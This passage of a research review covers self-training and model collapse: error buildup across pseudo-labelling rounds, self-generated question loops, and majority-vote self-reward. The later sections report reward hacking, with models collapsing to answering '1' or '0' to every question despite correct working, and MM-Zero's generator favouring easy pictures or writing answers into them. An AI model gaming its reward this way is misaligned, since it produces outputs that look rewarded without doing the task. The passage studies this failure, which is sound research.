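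The remaining failure can occur even when every label is correct, because the labels don't cover every kind of answer. The longest run in 01111 is four ones, and the longest in 11200 is two, but the joined string 0111111200 has a run of six. The rule gives four, so a filter has to reject the string. After filtering, no label contains a run longer than those in the original training strings, so the model never learns to report one. When a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half, accuracy was close to zero, with or without the filter. The overall score was still 97.6% because such strings are rare. More rounds cannot fix this, since they only repeat the kinds of answer that the rule can produce.

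In these experiments the researchers supplied the method for splitting each problem, so that information came from outside the model. The starting model could often use it without further training. When it answered the parts at test time and the program joined them, it solved 88.6% of the room problems and 94.9% of the command chains, compared with 80.9% and 88.1% for the model after twelve rounds of training. On sums the trained model did far better, 93.7% against 23.2%, because the joining rule fails on most long sums and the trained model no longer needed it. So the gain from the rounds came partly from moving a known method into the model's weights and, for sums, from extending that method.

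### Early rounds remove noise and later rounds lose signal

Repeated rounds can do harm even when no labelling step introduces a new mistake. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) shows this for linear regression with more input variables than examples. Only the first model learns from real labels, which contain random noise. In each later round, the previous model labels a fresh set of inputs, and a new model fits those labels exactly.

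With 100 variables and 50 examples, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the method picks the smallest. This keeps the part of the teacher's weights that the 50 new inputs can reveal and sets the rest to zero. Noise from the first round spreads evenly over all directions, so every round removes a good share of it. The true signal survives better if it lies in a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because almost any sample of inputs reveals that direction, but each round still loses a little of the signal.

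For the case with one such strong direction, Wu and colleagues derive the expected error after *t* rounds of relabelling as the sum of two parts, lost signal *B* and noise *V*:

$$B_t=r^2s\,\bigl(1-k^{t+1}\bigr)^2,\qquad V_t=\frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,k^{2t+2}+\frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau}$$

- *r*² is the size of the true signal.
- *s* is the variance of the inputs in the signal's direction, where the variance in every other direction is 1.
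- τ is the number of variables per example, minus one.
- *k* = *s*/(*s* + τ) is the share of the signal that each fit keeps.
- The noise part starts at σ²/τ + τ*sr*²/(*s* + τ)², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the real labels.

The noise obeys the recursion from the start of this section in all but one detail. The inherited share is 1/(1 + τ), which is always below 1, and the new error in each round comes from the random choice of inputs and shrinks over time. The lost signal only grows. With *s* = 25, twice as many variables as examples (τ = 1), and *r*² and σ² both equal to 1, the formulas give these errors:

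| Rounds of relabelling | Lost signal | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The total error falls at first, is lowest after two rounds, and then rises. After five rounds the model is worse than the one trained on the real labels, and in the long run its error approaches 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Every student exactly matches its teacher on the inputs it trains on, so the damage is on the inputs it did not see.

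The U shape appears only under certain conditions. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, signal and noise shrink at the same rate, and the error either rises every round or falls every round. If there are at least as many examples as variables, the student copies the teacher completely and further rounds change nothing. The result also depends on leaving out the real labels after the first round. Lee and colleagues kept their true sums in the training data throughout, which should slow the forgetting.

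Wu and colleagues tried the same loop on CIFAR-10 with a large image classifier. They gave random wrong labels to 40% of the first 10,000 images, then trained a new network from scratch in each of four rounds on new images labelled by the previous network. The test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0%. When 80% of the first labels were wrong, the error fell in every round, as expected from the theory when there is far more noise to remove. The later rise in the 40% case is only 1.4 points, so the experiment is consistent with the theory but a weak test of it.

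Wu and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop the loop without a separate set of true labels. Their method estimates each round's error from the original noisy examples. A model's error on the examples it learned from is misleadingly low, so the method corrects it according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on those examples' own labels. They prove that the estimate becomes exact as the data and the number of variables grow together, and in simulations it identified the round with the lowest error. The proof covers linear regression with fresh inputs in every round. For a neural network, the practical equivalent is choosing the round that scores best on held-out true labels, as Sanders and colleagues did with their speech system.

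In the theory, each model learns only from the labels of its immediate predecessor, which is a narrower procedure than most self-training. Wu, Yang and Sun call this "self-distillation" in the version of *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts* for the ICML machine-learning conference.

### A few large updates or many small ones

The best way to run a round depends on how many rounds there will be. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2026) analyses a classifier that separates two clouds of points with a flat boundary and receives a new batch of unlabelled points each round. The analysis uses a technique from statistical physics that lacks a full proof but usually predicts experiments correctly.

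With only a few rounds, the best approach is to discard unreliable pseudo-labels, use fairly hard labels, and let each round change the model a lot. With many rounds, soft labels and very small changes per round work better. Takahashi argues that when each change is small, the model picks up information from the unlabelled points with almost no noise. The speech experiments also favoured short rounds, though probably because the model then memorised fewer errors.

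In this analysis, self-training performs almost as well as a model trained on true labels for all the data when the two classes are about equally common. When one class is much rarer, it does much worse than that model, though still better than one trained on the labelled examples alone. Over many rounds, the boundary's offset, which sets its distance from each cloud, gets out of proportion to the weights that set its direction. The A-and-B line drifted for a similar reason when nine messages in ten were of kind A.

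Takahashi proposes two remedies. The first is to start with soft labels and harden them over the rounds. The second is to fix the offset at the first classifier's value, so that self-training changes only the direction. With both, the analysis predicts performance close to that of training on true labels, even with very unequal classes. But a fixed offset keeps its initial error. In the A-and-B example, where only the offset is learned, fixing it would keep the error at 2.3% instead of letting it climb above 4%, but would also prevent the improvement from 3.7% to 2.3% in the balanced case.

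### Recursive training as a random walk

Errors accumulate in yet another way when the model writes the inputs as well as the labels. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat this loop as a random walk, in which the model's parameters take a random step away from their previous values in every round. The simplest model is a single average. The first estimate comes from *n* real measurements with variance 1. The model then generates *n*₁ new measurements around that estimate, and the next model averages those, and so on. After *T* models, the variance of the estimate is

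$$\frac1n+\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}+\dots+\frac1{n_{T-1}}$$

With 100 measurements in each round, the first estimate is typically off by 0.1 and the hundredth by 1. Each sample is drawn correctly from the previous model, so the estimate drifts only because a finite sample never matches its source exactly.

The estimate moves less in each round when the sample is larger. If the sample size doubles each round, the variance never exceeds 2/*n*. Xu and colleagues show that the estimate stays near the truth in the long run if the sample size grows faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. If it grows only in proportion, the variance increases without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The increase is very slow, however, and after 1,000 rounds the variance is about 8.5 times that of the first estimate.

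Systematic errors accumulate much faster than random ones. Random steps partly cancel, so 100 steps of 0.1 lead to a typical distance of 1, but if all 100 steps go in the same direction, the distance is 10. Xu and colleagues simulated two methods with the same average error in any single round, one purely random and one partly systematic, and the partly systematic one moved away from the truth much faster. If the bias shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the sample has to grow faster than the square of the number of rounds to stop the drift. If the bias does not shrink at all, as with a teacher that mislabels every vanished top-up, no sample size can stop it.

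The spread of the data can also disappear. Xu and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in which each model estimated the variance of its predecessor's output from 100 samples. After 100 rounds, about a tenth of the runs had a variance below 5% of the true value, and after 500 rounds more than 70% did. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors usually shrinks, while in a few runs it grows enormously. The typical model therefore ends up producing nearly identical outputs.

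They also calculated how often a model trained this way beats the first one, which learned from real data. For estimating a single average with equal sample sizes, their formula gives 35% after one synthetic round and 19% after nine. Larger synthetic samples raise the chance, but never to 50%, because unlike the real messages in the A-and-B example, they contain no information about the truth that the first model lacked.

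## Do large language models keep improving on their own output?

Published experiments disagree on whether a large language model gets better or worse over several rounds of training on its own output. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru et al., 2026) traces the disagreement to how the experiments were designed. Those that found improvement mostly used capable models, generated data with carefully written prompts, filtered it, and tested the resulting models on tasks such as answering questions. Those that found decline mostly used tiny models, let them write freely, and measured how well the next model predicted the original training text. A model could get better at the tasks while getting worse at predicting the original training text, so part of the disagreement might come from what each group measured.

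### Free writing by a capable model

Nakamura and colleagues ran the naive procedure on capable models and took both measurements. They used the 7 and 13 billion weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each text from an empty prompt or from 3 or 64 tokens of the original training text.

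The scores below are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, in this case the original training text, so lower is better.

| Model | Real tokens in prompt | Score before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 11.0 → 11.8 |
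| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 11.0 → 12.0 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 11.0 → 12.0 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 9.6 → 10.2 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 9.6 → 10.1 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 9.6 → 10.1 |

The declines are small, but the average score fell in all 18 rounds. Both measures got worse, so a weak starting model and an unusual metric cannot fully explain the earlier reports of decline.

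Filtering helped very little. In one round with the 7B model and empty prompts, Nakamura and colleagues had the model write three billion tokens, ranked the texts by the model's own perplexity, and kept the lowest, middle or highest third. The model scored 59.9 before training and 59.5 after training on unfiltered text. With the three filters it scored 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, so filtering at best prevented the loss. Perplexity on the original text was slightly worse with every filter than without one. A model's own perplexity measures how well it predicts a text, which is a poor guide to whether the text is true or useful.

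Bad training settings could also have caused the decline, so they repeated one round with a billion tokens of real text that OLMo-2's developers had used for a later stage of training. The 7B model's score rose from 59.9 to 60.6, while its score with synthetic text in the same comparison was 59.7. The 13B model stayed at 65.3 with real text and fell to 64.5 with its own. The settings were therefore not at fault, but a billion tokens left little room for improvement, since even good text did nothing for the larger model's average. (More of the *original* training text took the 7B model to 66.3, but about half of that jump came from a single reading test, and the 13B model showed nothing like it.)

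The synthetic text also got worse from round to round. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-4o compare samples of it with samples of the original training text. For the 7B model with empty prompts, GPT-4o preferred the synthetic sample in 10.8% of pairs in the first round and 1.4% in the third. The text's diversity had no consistent relationship with the scores.

They conclude that decline is inherent in the naive procedure, and that reported self-improvement probably comes from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence" into the loop. Their experiments support the first claim, but they did not run a designed pipeline, so the second remains a conjecture.

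### A loop that writes its own questions

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that uses no outside data. It starts with two copies of the same model. One, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them.

To train the Challenger, the system has the Solver answer each new question ten times and calculates *p*, the share of answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward is

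$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, so the Challenger learns to write questions that the Solver finds uncertain. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which the most common answer got between three and seven of the ten votes. That answer becomes the pseudo-label, and reinforcement learning rewards the Solver for matching it.

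Unlike an ordinary confidence threshold, this filter discards the labels on which the Solver is most confident, because the Solver can learn little from a question it always answers the same way. The drawback is that the remaining labels are the doubtful ones.

Huang and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights, and measured its average score on seven maths benchmarks. They also tried using one model for both roles.

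| Round | Maths score | Correct labels | Maths score, one model in both roles | Correct labels, one model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 42.6 | | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The next two rounds together added one point, and the fourth lowered the score by 2.6, leaving it four points above where it started. The score rose slightly in the third round even though more than half the labels were wrong. When one model both wrote and answered the questions, the labels were less accurate in every round than with two models, and the score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

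The gains from R-Zero survived later training on correct answers. A model trained on human-labelled problems after R-Zero scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the labelled problems alone. Mixing the labelled problems into the R-Zero loop did no better than adding them afterwards, which agrees with Li and Zou's theoretical result that synthetic data does less harm when it comes first.

### Harder questions or a worse model?

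Label accuracy can fall because the questions get harder or because the model gets worse. In the error avalanche with sums, both happened together. Testing the same model on earlier and later questions shows whether the questions got harder, and testing earlier and later models on the same questions shows whether the model got worse.

Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and tested the Solver from every round on all of them, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct.

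| Who answers | Round 1 questions | Round 2 questions | Round 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 48.0% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Solver after round 1 | 59.0% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| Solver after round 2 | 57.0% | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Solver after round 3 | 61.0% | 53.5% | 50.5% |
| Pseudo-labels (majority vote) | 79.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% |

The round 1 Solver scored 12 points lower on the third set of questions than on the first, so the questions probably got harder. On each set, the round 3 Solver did at least as well as the earlier ones, so the model does not seem to have deteriorated by then. However, the untrained model did best on the round 2 questions, which doesn't fit a steady rise in difficulty. Each set has 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Part of the round 1 Solver's drop may also come from its recent training on questions in the style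 of round 1.

The table stops before round 4, when the benchmark score fell. The labels for that round were the least accurate so far, even though they came from the round 3 Solver, which had the highest benchmark score of all. A deteriorating model is therefore unlikely to be the reason label accuracy fell. The model got worse after training on those less accurate labels.

Wrong labels may not be the only cause of the drop. Huang and colleagues ran the loop on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and found nearly the same label accuracy in each round at every size, as one would expect if each Challenger adjusts its questions to its own Solver. Yet the smallest model's score peaked after round 1 and the largest model's after round 3. The smallest model therefore got worse when trained on labels that were 53% correct, while the largest still improved on labels that were 49% correct.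 Huang and colleagues conclude that no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline. They suggest loss of diversity and amplified biases as other possible causes but did not test either.

The exact accuracy of the labels is uncertain. When Gemini, Google's model, judged a larger sample, 71%, 56% and 49% of the labels from the first three rounds were correct, which is 8 to 14 percentage points lower than in the GPT-4o comparison. Accuracy fell from round to round with both judges.

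### Challenging the majority answer

In *AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes questions, answers them and criticises the answers. In each round it writes 1,000 maths and science questions and answers each one 16 times. The system keeps the questions whose answers disagree moderately and labels them without taking a vote.

Suppose seven of the 16 answers to a question are 12, five are 15, and the other four are all different. A majority vote would choose 12. AERO instead gives the model a solution that ends in 12, tells it to assume the solution contains an error, and has it solve the problem again. It does the same with a solution that ends in 15. If both new attempts give the same answer, that answer becomes the label, even if it is 15. If they differ, AERO doesn't use the question to train the model to answer. The idea is that a model told to assume an error should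 reach a correct answer again more easily than a common wrong one.

Gao and colleagues compared majority voting with AERO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over five rounds, checking the labels against answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell from 70.0% to 62.3%, 44.5%, 43.3% and 35.06%. AERO's labels were 72.3%, 75.0%, 64.5%, 61.0% and 50.9% correct. Part of AERO's lead may come from discarding questions, since it labels a question only when two attempts agree, while majority voting labels every question.

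They attribute the decline to harder questions but, unlike Huang and colleagues, did not test a fixed model on every round's questions. The benchmark results support their explanation. Qwen3-4B-Base's average over nine benchmarks of maths, physics and general knowledge rose in every round, from 44.7 to 49.2, which would be surprising if the model were getting worse at answering questions. The gain in the last round was only 0.4 points.

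The model also improved more with better labels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 45.7 and reached 48.5 with AERO's labels, but only 46.9 when the system used a majority vote instead. Both of these later scores are the best from any of the five rounds, so they slightly overstate how well each version performed.

The order of training also mattered. When the system trained on questions and answers from the same round, its maths performance fell below the starting model's by the last rounds. Gao and colleagues think the model had already mastered the kind of question it was learning to write. They instead train on the current round's questions and the previous round's answers, which delays the learning of answers by one round. Maths, physics and general reasoning then all kept improving. A loop can therefore decline for reasons other than wrong labels.

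### Label accuracy on a fixed set of problems

Label accuracy is easier to measure when the questions don't change. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 existing maths problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 10. The seed set was 2,000 easy problems, rated 3 to 4.5, with true answers. The other 18,000, rated 5 to 10, formed the unlabelled pool.

EasyRL first trains the model on the seed set by reinforcement learning. The model then answers each problem in the pool twice, and if the two answers agree, that answer becomes the label. From the remaining problems, the system selects the 30% with the least uncertainty, shows the model its own answers, and has it choose one or solve the problem again. It trains the model on the seed set and the new labels together, then repeats the procedure on the leftover problems.

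After each round, Yu and colleagues measured label accuracy on the full pool and on the leftovers. The figures for three models are:

| Model | Full pool, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Leftovers, rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.9%, 37.1%, 38.3% | 24.7%, 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1%, 46.0%, 46.5% | 29.5%, 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.7%, 24.4%, 25.3% | 18.4%, 13.9% |

The full pool contains the same problems in every round, so accuracy there rose because the models improved. Accuracy on the leftover problems fell because each round had already removed the ones the model found easiest. The labels used for training therefore became much less accurate even though the model was improving.

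By round 3, only about one in seven new labels was correct, yet the 1.5B model's average on five maths benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.3 in that round. The 2,000 true labels stayed in the training data throughout, which probably limited the damage. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns nothing from some wrong labels, because when none of its attempts matches the label, they all get the same reward.

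Yu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model for two more rounds. Its average score fell from 40.4 after round 4 to 39.5 after round 5, which they read as a possible sign of accumulated errors. The evidence for a decline is weak. One of the five benchmarks, AMC 2023, has only 40 problems, and the model solved two fewer in round 5. Those two problems lowered the average by one point, more than the entire 0.9-point drop. On the largest of the five benchmarks, the score was still rising.

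The paper's main claim, that EasyRL with 2,000 true labels beats ordinary training with true labels for all 20,000 problems, also depends on a small benchmark. The 1.5B model averaged 40.3 with EasyRL and 39.5 with full labelling. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the EasyRL model solved four and the fully labelled model solved one. On the other four benchmarks, the fully labelled model was ahead by about 1.5 points on average. EasyRL came close to full labelling with a tenth of the labels, which is impressive, but it didn't clearly beat it.

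### Questions about pictures the model draws

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can also generate its own training data. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three copies of one model. The Proposer describes a picture, such as a chart, and writes an easy question with its answer and a hard question without a trusted answer. The Coder writes code that draws the picture. The Solver answers both questions, and its most common answer to the hard question becomes that question's pseudo-label.

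Two steps in this loop check the model's work. First, a program tries to draw the picture from the code, and its success doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Then the Solver must answer the easy question correctly more than half the time, which suggests that the picture contains what the Proposer described. The second check is weaker because all three copies of the model could share a misconception. Neither check tests the label on the hard question.

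Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average score on ten benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 53.0, 53.1, 54.1, 54.2 and 54.5 over five rounds. Li and colleagues emphasise that it was still rising, though the last two rounds added only 0.4 points. (Their text gives 56.6 for round 5, but their ten scores average 54.5.) The 4B model gained about three points in the first round and did not improve after that. Its code produced a usable picture only about 40% of the time, compared with about 70% for the larger models, so it had fewer valid examples to learn from.

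The gains depended on the reward rules. When Li and colleagues removed a penalty for drawing the same kind of picture too often, the score rose from 50.3 to 51.7 in round 1, then fell to 51.3 and 49.4, because the Proposer had learned to favour histograms and other easy-to-draw pictures. When they instead removed the limit on the reward for easy questions, the pictures increasingly had the answers written in them, and the score levelled off at 52.3. Both changes reduced coverage or difficulty. Li and colleagues did not measure label accuracy, but it would not have revealed these problems.

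### More data after a plateau

*RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to draw a box on an aerial photograph around a region that meets a described need, such as a place to resettle people after an earthquake. A verifier model then looks at the boxed region with a little of its surroundings and judges whether it meets the request, whereas ordinary training would compare the box with one drawn by a person. The reward is the verifier's probability of "yes", minus a penalty for very large boxes.

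A separate model serves as the verifier at first. In each later round, a frozen copy of the previous round's model takes over, so the model learns from its own judgement. This can help if judging a region is easier than finding one. Yao and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B found the right region in 43.9% of cases but approved 66.7% of correct regions. This comparison favours judging, because a verifier that always answered "yes" would approve 100% of correct regions. More usefully, they found that a verifier gave an average "yes" probability of 86% to correct boxes, 35% to boxes shifted away from the target and 9% to regions without a target.

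Over six rounds, the share of boxes that overlapped the correct region by at least half rose from 63.2% to 71.3%. A model trained on boxes drawn by people scored lower, at 68.1%, but its boxes fitted the targets more closely on average. The last round added only half a percentage point, so the gains had nearly stopped.

Yao and colleagues then doubled the number of training requests at each step, and the gains stayed substantial in the later steps. They conclude that the plateau came mainly from the limited data. The experiment supports this only in part, because the added requests came from the same dataset, and the growing collection may only have been catching up with the full one. Still, it is plausible that more real images would help, since they contain information that the model's own output lacks.

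### The same labels with a different training method

More unlabelled data can also help or hurt depending on how the model learns from its own labels. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, Kulkarni (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read attributes such as colour or pattern from shop photographs. After training on 120 listings labelled by GPT-4o-mini, it answered 75.1% of the test questions correctly. It then answered each question about up to 5,000 unlabelled listings seven times, and any answer given more than half the time became the label.

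Plain self-training taught the model to reproduce the answers that matched the label. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead pairs a matching answer with a non-matching one and raises the probability of the matching answer relative to the other.

| Unlabelled listings | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 78.5% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 66.0% |
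| DPO | 81.6% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.7% |

The test had 7,145 manually checked answers, so chance can't explain a gap of nearly 20 points. Kulkarni suspects that plain training on very similar answers concentrated the model's probability on a few outputs and reinforced early mistakes. DPO also needs a non-matching answer, so questions on which all seven answers agreed contributed nothing to it. If all seven were wrong, the mistake could enter plain training but not DPO. Kulkarni did not report label accuracy, and the two methods' labels would have diverged after the first update, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from the training method.

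### What the longer-lasting loops have in common

EasyRL, MM-Zero and RemoteZero each use something from outside the model in every round. EasyRL keeps its true labels, MM-Zero runs a drawing program, and RemoteZero uses real photographs. This fits the conjecture of Nakamura and colleagues. R-Few, a later system, adds a small amount of human-labelled data to a loop like R-Zero's. But AERO improved for five rounds without any of these, so outside information does not fully distinguish loops that keep improving from those that decline. Like the other systems, AERO does have human-written rules for choosing questions and labels.

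Models that start out weaker also seem to stop improving sooner. The smallest R-Zero model peaked after one round, the smaller MM-Zero model stopped improving after one, and AERO's gains levelled off earliest in a model with 3 billion weights. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that only their weaker addition models did worse when trained on more of their own sums. The comparison is only suggestive, because none of the loops ran for more than six rounds, and R-Zero's 4B model also showed no sign of decline until its fourth.

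Label accuracy is missing for two of the three most encouraging cases. Li and colleagues did not report it for MM-Zero's hard questions, and RemoteZero's verifier score measures how readily a model approves correct regions, not how often its rewards are right. The accuracy figures for R-Zero and AERO come from other language models' judgments. Only EasyRL's problems came with known answers, so it is the only case where we can say with confidence that the labels on a fixed set of questions improved.

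## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

R-Zero rewarded its Solver for matching its own most common answer, but the questions also changed in every round. Simpler experiments use a fixed set of existing problems, so the effect of the reward is easier to see. Accuracy usually climbs at first, sometimes as fast as when the model is rewarded for matching the true answers. If training goes on long enough, accuracy often collapses, because the model learns to earn the reward without solving the problems.

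### One vote, step by step

Reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward works like this:

1. The model writes *n* answers to a problem, often 16 or 32, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. A program counts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Every answer that matches the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.
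5. The updated model answers the next problems, and the program takes new votes.

The reward for the *i*-th answer is

$$r_i=\mathbf 1\bigl[a_i=\operatorname{maj}(a_1,\dots,a_n)\bigr]$$

where maj picks the most common answer. The true answer is not in the formula.

Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model writes eight answers. Four end in 15, three in 12 and one in 9. A common version of step 4 subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other seven answers. Each 15 then scores 1 − 3/7 = +0.57. The other four answers, including the three correct ones, each score 0 − 4/7 = −0.57, so training discourages them.

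He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far one update can raise the majority answer's probability *p*:

$$p_{\text{new}}\le\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Under this formula, one update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by at most *e* to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Suppose each update doubles the odds, the vote keeps choosing 15, and the model starts with probabilities of 50% for 15, 37.5% for 12 and 12.5% for 9.

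| Updates | Probability of 15 (wrong) | Probability of 12 (correct) | Chance that none of 8 answers is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 27% |
| 3 | 89% | 8% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 4% | 70% |

In an early vote, 12 can also beat 15 by luck. This would happen in about 28% of first votes with eight answers and about 20% with 32. Larger votes are less noisy, but on a problem like this one they also pick the wrong answer more often.

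*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The harm this does depends on the problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majority answers on several benchmarks rose sharply with difficulty.

### Why accuracy rises first

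The same process helps on problems where the most common answer is right. If 12 had started at 50%, training would have pushed it towards 100%. The most common of many answers is often more accurate than a single answer, so training brings the model's single answers closer to that accuracy.

If training only strengthens majorities, a model whose majority answer is right on 60 of 100 problems will end up solving only those 60. To test how often training changes an answer, He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 maths problems, one at a time. They used a related reward, based on low uncertainty instead of a majority vote. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

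He et al. found that performance on unseen problems sometimes improved even when training had strengthened wrong answers. They suggest that the model learns to rely more on its own confidence in general, which helps as long as its confident answers tend to be correct.

### Collapse to a single answer

A model that solves every problem correctly every time earns the full reward of 1. So does a model that answers "1" to every question, because all its answers to each question agree. Always answering "1" is much easier to learn. Once a model does this, all its answers to a problem earn the same reward, so step 4 favours none of them and the reward does not push the model to change back.

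In 2025, researchers tested the majority-vote reward under the name Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, which generated 32 answers per problem. The training sets were MATH-12K, AIME competition problems from 1983–2023, and DAPO, a harder collection. For comparison, they also trained the model with true answers, then tested both versions on more recent competition problems.

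On MATH-12K, SRT gained about as much as training with true answers. On the old AIME problems, it did as well or better over ten passes through the data. The votes became more accurate at first, so early updates improved the labels for later ones.

On DAPO, SRT again kept pace early on with training on true answers. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward it gave itself jumped. Training on true answers kept improving the model throughout. After 1,200 steps, the SRT model answered every question with "1" surrounded by meaningless text. For example, its whole reply to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage" followed by the answer 1.

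A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, showed much the same pattern, with stable results on MATH-12K, mixed results on the old AIME problems and a collapse on DAPO. The SRT researchers suspect that harder problems cause the collapse sooner because the model can more easily stop solving them and agree with itself instead.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early in training, rewards based on majority voting matched or beat rewards based on true answers on three benchmarks. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while its accuracy and the model's test scores fell. They tried to prevent this by tuning four training settings for each of five self-given rewards. Some settings mattered a lot, especially the number of answers per problem. But nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and the most stable ones lasted about 1,000 steps. He and colleagues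 conclude that the decline may be a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. However, all these runs started from a small model, and a model with more reliable confidence might last much longer.

### Right reasoning and the answer "0"

The SRT model's text had become gibberish, but a model can also collapse while its reasoning still looks sensible. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science problems using majority votes over 16 answers. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

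The paper includes two of the model's answers from step 846. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave its final answer as 0. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because every other attempt at those questions also ended in 0. The model could still solve these problems, but training had taught it to ignore the solution when writing the final answer.

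This may explain a result in *Co-rewarding* (2025), which tested models before and after they collapsed on maths problems. With a majority-vote reward, scores fell substantially on four maths benchmarks but stayed about the same on programming and a broad test of knowledge. The vote counts only the answer in a marked final box, which the other tests did not use for scoring. When the reward was based on the model's certainty instead, the programming and knowledge scores fell too. A test with a different answer format from the training could therefore miss the collapse.

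Agreement can also grow without any visible collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and measured the share of its answers that matched the majority. This share rose much faster when the model was rewarded for matching the majority vote than when it was rewarded for matching the true answers, but accuracy did not rise to match. The share peaked at around step 125, and accuracy levelled off too.

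### More problems can make the collapse more likely

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems, so a model trained on 32 problems saw each one 600 times, and a model trained on 16,384 saw most of them only once. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model consistently learned to exploit the reward. When they repeated the three smaller sizes with three random seeds, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did.

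Here, more data seems to change what the model learns, not just how exactly it copies errors. With 32 problems, the model can settle on a fixed answer to each one and then has nothing more to gain. With thousands of new problems, this no longer works, and the model becomes more likely to learn a single habit that earns the reward on all of them. The SRT researchers and He et al. both propose similar explanations, but neither group tests them directly. Size cannot be the only factor, because SRT's model remained stable on MATH-12K, which is large but easier.

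Training on a small set is safe but brings limited gains. The SRT researchers trained their model on unlabelled test questions and compared it with a majority vote among the untrained model's answers, which needs no training. The trained model did somewhat better, and its advantage was greater on larger test sets. It gave the same answer in nearly all its attempts at any one question, as the theory predicts.

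### Copying an error and exploiting the reward

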